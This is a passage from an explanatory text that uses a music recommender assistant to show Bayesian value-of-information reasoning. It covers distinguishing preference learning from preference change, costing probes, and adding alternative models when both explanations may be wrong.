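Suppose the assistant recommended a lot of jazz before our listener switched. It can now play jazz every evening or keep offering a mix. If the listener learned that they enjoy jazz, playing it every evening is worth 10 to them. If the recommendations changed their taste, the assistant's designers count it as 0, because they don't want the assistant to build on tastes it created. A mix is worth 6 either way. If the two explanations are equally likely, playing jazz every evening has an average value of 5, so the assistant should offer the mix. It should switch to jazz only if the probability that the listener learned is above 0.6.

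Showing the programme to a similar listener can lead the assistant to play jazz every evening. If that listener switches, the probability of learning is 0.78 and playing jazz every evening is worth 7.8. If they don't, the assistant stays with the mix, which is worth 6. The expected value is 0.45 × 7.8 + 0.55 × 6 = 6.8 with the probe and 6 without it, so the probe is worth running if doing so loses less than 0.8 in value.

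Repeating the choice can't change the decision, because the assistant would offer the mix whatever the result. If the first listener chooses jazz again, the probability of learning rises only to 0.56, and if they go back to pop, it falls to 0.25. The probe gains 0.05 bits of information, but it isn't worth any time or effort here.

A more informative probe can also be worthless by itself. Suppose the mix is worth 8 instead of 6. The assistant then needs a probability of learning above 0.8. One similar listener who switches raises it only to 0.78, so an assistant that judged one probe at a time would never start. But two who switch would raise it to 0.92. The assistant can plan to show the programme to one listener, and then to a second only if the first switches. This plan has an average value of 8.33, which is 0.33 more than the mix, and needs 1.45 probes on average. It is worth following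 if each probe reduces the value by less than about 0.23.

A probe takes up the person's time, may reduce their privacy and could itself alter the taste. A single question may be almost no burden, while a month without pop could burden the listener more than the answer is worth. Probes also burden other people, such as the similar listeners who see the programme. An assistant should therefore rank probes by the value of their information minus these burdens. If it ranked them only by how much information they provide, it would keep questioning the listener about things that make no difference to them.

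The calculation also depends on how the designers value each outcome. They assign 0 to a taste created by recommendations, which is an ethical judgement that no probe can test. If they valued a created taste as much as a discovered one, the assistant would always play jazz, and finding out why the listener switched would not change its choice.

### When neither explanation is right

The method described so far divides all the probability between learning and change. If the real cause is something else, one of these two will still come out as more probable, perhaps by a wide margin.

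Suppose the listener has started sharing the account with a housemate who likes pop. The assistant repeats the choice ten times, and the account goes back to pop in six of them. The assistant expects a return to pop in 10% of choices after learning and 30% after a change of taste, so starting from even odds, it assigns a 99.6% probability to a change. But even with a 30% chance each time, six or more returns in ten should happen less than 5% of the time. Researchers can catch such errors by checking how well the leading explanation predicts the responses, as well as whether it does better than its rival.

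The assistant can also include a third model, "neither". Suppose it starts "neither" at a probability of 10%, splits the rest equally between learning and change, and assumes that under "neither" the chance of a return to pop is 50%. After six returns in ten, "neither" has a probability of 55% and change has 45%. After twelve in twenty, "neither" rises to 87%.

The third model also has to make a prediction, and if that prediction is vague, the other models can easily outperform it. If it treats every possible rate of return as equally likely, the same six returns in ten raise its probability to only 35%. It is better to list the most likely other causes, such as a slip, a higher price, a tiring week or a shared account, and give each its own predictions. This also changes which probe is best, because once a shared account is a possible cause, asking who was listening may reveal more than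 any number of repeated choices.

Adding models doesn't protect the method if all of them are wrong. Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who judged patients by if-then rules or by features unavailable to the algorithm, while the algorithm assumed a weighted sum. When the mismatch was large, choosing questions carefully did about as well as picking them at random. Sloman and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which random questions did better than adaptive ones, because the adaptive method kept choosing questions about differences that were important under its wrong model. A researcher who doubts the models can therefore keep some probes random. This loses a little efficiency but may reveal responses that none of the models predicted.

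A person may also have both learned about their preferences and changed them. In that case, a 78% probability of learning doesn't mean that learning caused 78% of the switch. To estimate each process's share, researchers need a model that includes both and splits the rise in the value of jazz between them, as with the information treatments.
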